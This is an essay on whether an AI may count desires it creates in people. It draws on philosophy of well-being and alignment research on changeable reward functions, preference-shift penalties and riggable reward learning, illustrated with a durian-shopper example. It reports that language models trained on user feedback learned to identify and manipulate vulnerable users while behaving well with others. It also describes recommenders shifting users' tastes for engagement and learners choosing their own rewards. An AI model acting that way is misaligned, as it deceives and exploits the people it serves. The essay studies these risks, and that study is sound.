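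Other cases suggest that creating a desire and then satisfying it need not benefit a person. Derek Parfit imagined injecting someone with a drug whose only effect is that she wakes every morning with a strong desire for more of it, which she can satisfy at once. Christoph Fehige imagined painting the tree nearest to Sydney Opera House red and giving Kate a pill that makes her wish it were red. Neither seems to be a favour. Connie Rosati's explanation is that what is good for a person must suit her. Hypnosis or indoctrination could make her care about almost anything, but it would then suit her only because someone had "made [her] to fit" it.

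Yu instead attributes such reactions to desires that the examples leave out. Most people don't mind coming to love classical music because their friends play it, but would mind if a drug made them love it. In an example from Dorsey, a pilot called Faith can become an astronaut, as she has long wanted, or take a pill that makes her want to remain a pilot. Yu gives each of these desires a strength of 5, and supposes that Faith also wants, with a strength of 3, to keep her ambition. Becoming an astronaut then scores 8 (5 + 3), and taking the pill scores 2 (5 − 3).

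But the pill might also make her want to have lost her old ambition. If that new desire has a strength of 3, the pill scores 5. At a strength of 6, it scores 8 and the options tie. Yu accepts that she would then have no self-interested reason to prefer either option, though self-respect might still give her a reason to become an astronaut. This concession matters more for an AI than for a theory of well-being, because a system that can change what people want may also be able to make them glad of the change. If it simply adds up satisfaction, it has a reason to do both.

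### Why created desires are hard to exclude

Dietz defends two principles that make it difficult to solve the problem by leaving created desires out of the sum. The first is that satisfying a person's desire benefits her, wherever the desire came from. If someone has hypnotised a woman into wanting a copy of *The Song of Roland*, a medieval poem, she is better off with a copy. The second concerns a bystander who knows the hypnosis is coming but can't prevent it. If he orders the book in advance, so that it arrives when she wants it, he benefits her too.

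A rule that excludes desires with the wrong kind of cause breaks the first principle, because it implies that the hypnotised woman would gain nothing from her book. It would still count every new satisfied desire with an acceptable cause as a gain, which the reactive view denies.

Excluding future desires breaks the second principle, since the woman doesn't want the book when the bystander orders it. Excluding them also makes it hard to explain why someone who cares only about today should save for old age. Another option is to judge every possible course of events by the desires the person actually has. But if the hypnosis happens, this implies that the book would have benefited her even if nobody had hypnotised her and she had never wanted it.

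Idealisation doesn't help much either. The woman's present self, if fully informed, may see no point in the book, but relying on that self means ignoring her future desires again. If her future self also counts, that self may still want the book after any amount of reflection.

Fehige's solution is that satisfying a desire never adds anything good and only prevents the harm of frustration. Creating a desire and then satisfying it therefore leaves the person neither better nor worse off. This view is very hard to accept, because it implies that even a life in which someone got everything she wanted would be no better for her than never having been born.

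### A liking that counts for one assistant but not another

Dietz then considers the proposal that satisfying a desire benefits someone, from an agent's point of view at a given time, only if the desire's existence doesn't depend on what that agent does then. The hypnotist therefore can't count the woman's desire for the book when deciding whether to hypnotise her, but the bystander can count it, and so can the hypnotist afterwards.

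Dietz doesn't discuss AI, so applying the proposal to shopping assistants goes beyond the paper. Suppose an assistant is deciding whether to recommend durian to a shopper, and the recommendation would lead her to taste it and form a lasting desire for it. That desire doesn't yet count for this assistant. It may still recommend the fruit because she already wants delicious food or likes trying new things. A second assistant, which handles her grocery orders and has no influence on the first, foresees the recommendation and can reserve a durian before the season ends. Her desire for durian will exist whatever the second assistant does, so reserving the fruit benefits her. A week later, when she already has the desire, it counts for the first assistant too.

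If one company runs both assistants, it can't avoid the restriction by dividing the work between them. The company decides whether the desire will exist, so it may not count the desire in making that decision.

The restriction also makes the dispute over discovery matter in practice. If the shopper already prefers durian without knowing it, the preference doesn't depend on the recommendation, and the first assistant may count it. A company that would profit from a new liking therefore has a motive to call it a discovery.

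Dietz admits that the proposal has serious problems. How well someone's life is going would depend on who is asking and when. A bystander, or the hypnotist looking back, would still see the creation of the desire as a benefit, which the reactive view was meant to rule out. If the woman has no control over the hypnosis, even she should regard it as a benefit beforehand, although the hypnotist may not. Another awkward result is that if an assistant lets the shopper decide whether to taste durian, her future desire doesn't count even for her, because it depends on her own choice.

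Dorsey avoids making well-being relative by putting the restriction on reasons for action. On this account, the pill could make Faith better off without giving her any self-interested reason to take it. Dietz finds it hard to see how that is possible, but allows that other reasons, such as respect for autonomy, can weigh against creating desires. This may be the most workable position for an AI. The AI can admit that the shopper would be better off loving durian and still lack permission to bring that about without asking her.

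### Initial, current and final rewards

AI researchers face the same problem when a system learns a reward function and can also change it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe such situations with five parts:

M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

S, A and T are states, actions and transition probabilities, as in CIRL. But here each θ in Θ is a state of mind the person could be in, with its own reward function R_θ, and the person's state of mind can change. T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that the world moves to state s′ and the person to state of mind θ′, so the AI's action a can affect both. Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous if no policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have.

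A designer then has to choose which θ to use to evaluate each step. Suppose an assistant plans the shopper's dessert once a week for four weeks. At first, mango is worth 2 to her and durian −3. If the assistant serves durian in the first week, durian is worth 4 to her and mango 1 from the second week on. The table compares two plans by her initial tastes, her tastes at the time of each dessert, and her final tastes.

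| Whose tastes judge the desserts | Mango every week | Durian every week |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 2 × 4 = 8 | −3 × 4 = −12 |
| Current | 2 × 4 = 8 | −3 + (4 × 3) = 9 |
| Final | 2 × 4 = 8 | 4 × 4 = 16 |

Maximising the final reward strongly favours changing her tastes. Her disgust in the first week doesn't count, because she no longer feels it when she does the judging. Even if the assistant planned only one dessert, durian would win by 4 to 2. Carroll and colleagues say this objective gives an AI "carte blanche" to influence people. They liken it to standard RLHF, where the judgements also come afterwards, so a chatbot can earn a better score by flattering or persuading the judge. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were open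 to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving well with the rest.

Current reward counts her first-week disgust, but later pleasure can outweigh it. With three desserts, the mango plan wins by 6 to 5, and the fourth makes the difference. Carroll and colleagues give a darker example with the same structure. Showing Bob conspiracy theories loses 100 points by his present standards but gains 100 points each time once he has become a conspiracy theorist, so the conversion produces a net gain from the third time onwards. They compare this objective to recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over time.

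Having an AI plan less far ahead removes some of these incentives but can create others. For instance, a system that optimizes only for the next click has an incentive to show clickbait, while one that plans further ahead can account for the trust that clickbait would lose it.

Initial reward protects the shopper from the durian plan, but it also blocks changes she would welcome. If she came to love durian at a friend's dinner party in the second week, the assistant would keep serving mango. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what a man named Charlie wants at the outset, when he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot keeps encouraging those patterns after he would have begun to question them.

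Maximizing a person's initial reward can also give an AI a reason to change that person. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but once he became one, he would hate it. An AI that serves his initial ambition will push him into becoming a poet and keep him one, even though each step of that life is worth −10 by his new standards.

Under the choice-relative proposal, the assistant would handle the four desserts differently than under any of the three objectives. In the first week, it couldn't count the liking it was about to create, so it would serve mango. If the friend's dinner party had already changed her, the assistant would serve durian.

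The numbers alone can't show whether a change is good. The durian column could describe an assistant that introduces her to a fruit she goes on to love, or an app that hides every other dessert until she gives in. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about Bob's case, where a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence look desirable.

They compare eight objectives. One that they propose allows only policies that are at least as good as doing nothing according to every reward function the person could come to have. If doing nothing means that she buys her usual mangoes, finding her a supplier of riper ones would pass, because she would prefer riper mangoes with either set of tastes. The durian plan fails because her initial tastes give it −12, against 8 for doing nothing. The friend's dish would also fail if she disliked it at first. Doing nothing always passes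 and is sometimes the only policy that does. They conclude that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are impractically cautious.

### Penalising changes in preference

An AI could instead be allowed to influence people's preferences but be penalized for it. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues suggested how a company might do this before releasing a new recommender. The company would first train a model on records of what users saw and chose, and use it to predict how their preferences would develop under the new system. It would then compare these predictions with changes it considers safe. Carroll and colleagues tried two standards of safety. One was the preferences users started with, and the other was the preferences users would develop if a recommender showed them items at random, which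 the researchers call "natural" shifts.

They tested the idea on simulated users whose preferences tended to drift towards whatever was convenient. The penalised system was trained to do well by users' current, initial and natural preferences together. The scores show how much value users' choices had by each standard, averaged over 1,000 runs:

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
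|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The unpenalised planner achieved the highest engagement, but its recommendations had slightly negative value when judged by the preferences users started with. Adding the penalty reduced engagement by about 30% and removed most of this problem. The penalty still worked when the system trained on a learned model of the users instead of on the simulated users themselves.

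These results show that the penalty can work, but they don't show that real recommenders need it, because Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that a recommender would do better by changing its users. Training also rewarded the penalised system for meeting the two added standards, so its good performance on them is unsurprising.

The penalty also applies whether or not the person welcomes the change. A random feed would rarely introduce the shopper to durian gradually, so a recommender that did so would be penalised even if she was grateful. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalise some harmless systems.

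### Learning a preference without choosing the answer

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) calls an AI's learning process riggable if the AI can choose the answer it will learn. In the paper's example, a child will take up whichever career a parent recommends. Banking would bring a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. If the parents are sure to agree, asking either one reveals an answer that already exists. But if the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the answer by choosing whom to ask.

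A learning process is unriggable if the AI's actions can't shift the expected result, but this standard isn't strict enough. Suppose a coin toss decides both which side a chess program plays and whether it is rewarded when white wins or when black wins, so that it is normally rewarded when its own side wins. Before the toss, the program can swap the two rewards. Each reward still has a 50% chance, so the process is unriggable, but after the swap the program is rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning. Armstrong and colleagues therefore also define a stricter standard, calling a process uninfluenceable if what the AI learns depends only on facts outside its control.

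Durian could be either kind of case. If the first occasion makes no lasting difference, the assistant learns something about the shopper from a tasting. If it does, as in the earlier example of the wedding and the train, an assistant that picks the occasion is in the same position as the child picking a parent. The strict standard suits an AI that is discovering tastes, but it gives the assistant no guidance when there is no earlier fact to discover.

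### Limits on influence, and changes people would welcome

Recent work has turned to which changes are acceptable. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that when people's moral judgements shift, an AI needs to know what caused the shift before its designers can decide which judgement to follow. A later judgement deserves more weight if people were forming their views as they deliberated. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) raises a similar problem for AI companions, and notes that it remains hard to tell legitimate changes of preference from undue influence.

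Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think the earlier objective of never doing worse than inaction would too often lead an AI to do nothing. They propose several limits instead. One caps how far and how fast an AI may move someone's preferences away from a baseline, which might be minimal intervention or, for a teaching program, what a human tutor would do. Another requires that, at the end, the person doesn't regret how things went.

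Each limit has a gap that the other only partly fills. A cap on the size of a change in taste doesn't distinguish between a friend and an advertising campaign if either would raise the shopper's liking for durian by 7 points. The test of whether she would approve in hindsight uses her final tastes, so she will approve of the durian plan. Kanwal and Tran also concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when someone's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination.

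*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) emphasises the harm of refusing change. A system that learns only from past preferences gives a person's future selves no weight, and in the paper's experiments, tying systems more tightly to past preferences consistently made the population worse off. The paper cites the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's proposal to weigh the values of past, present and future selves together.

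In the dessert example, the shopper's present self scores the mango plan 8 and the durian plan −12. The self she would become scores them 4 and 16. If the later self gets a weight of w and the present self gets 1 − w, mango scores 8 − 4w and durian scores 28w − 12, so durian wins once w exceeds 0.625. But the later self exists only if the assistant serves the durian, so counting her scores beforehand lets the assistant justify its plan by a liking that the plan itself would create.

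The shopper's present wishes about being changed may be a better guide. Carroll and colleagues note that their model can't represent such wishes directly, and suggest using reward functions that score the change from one state of mind to another. She might be happy for an assistant to broaden her tastes with an occasional spoonful, but object to an app that wears her down with clips. She has that preference before the assistant or the app acts, so the assistant may count it even on the choice-relative proposal. Her preference also distinguishes two histories that would give the same numbers in the dessert table. She could change her mind about the clips too, but if, after a month of watching them, she says she no longer objects, the app shouldn't treat that as permission.
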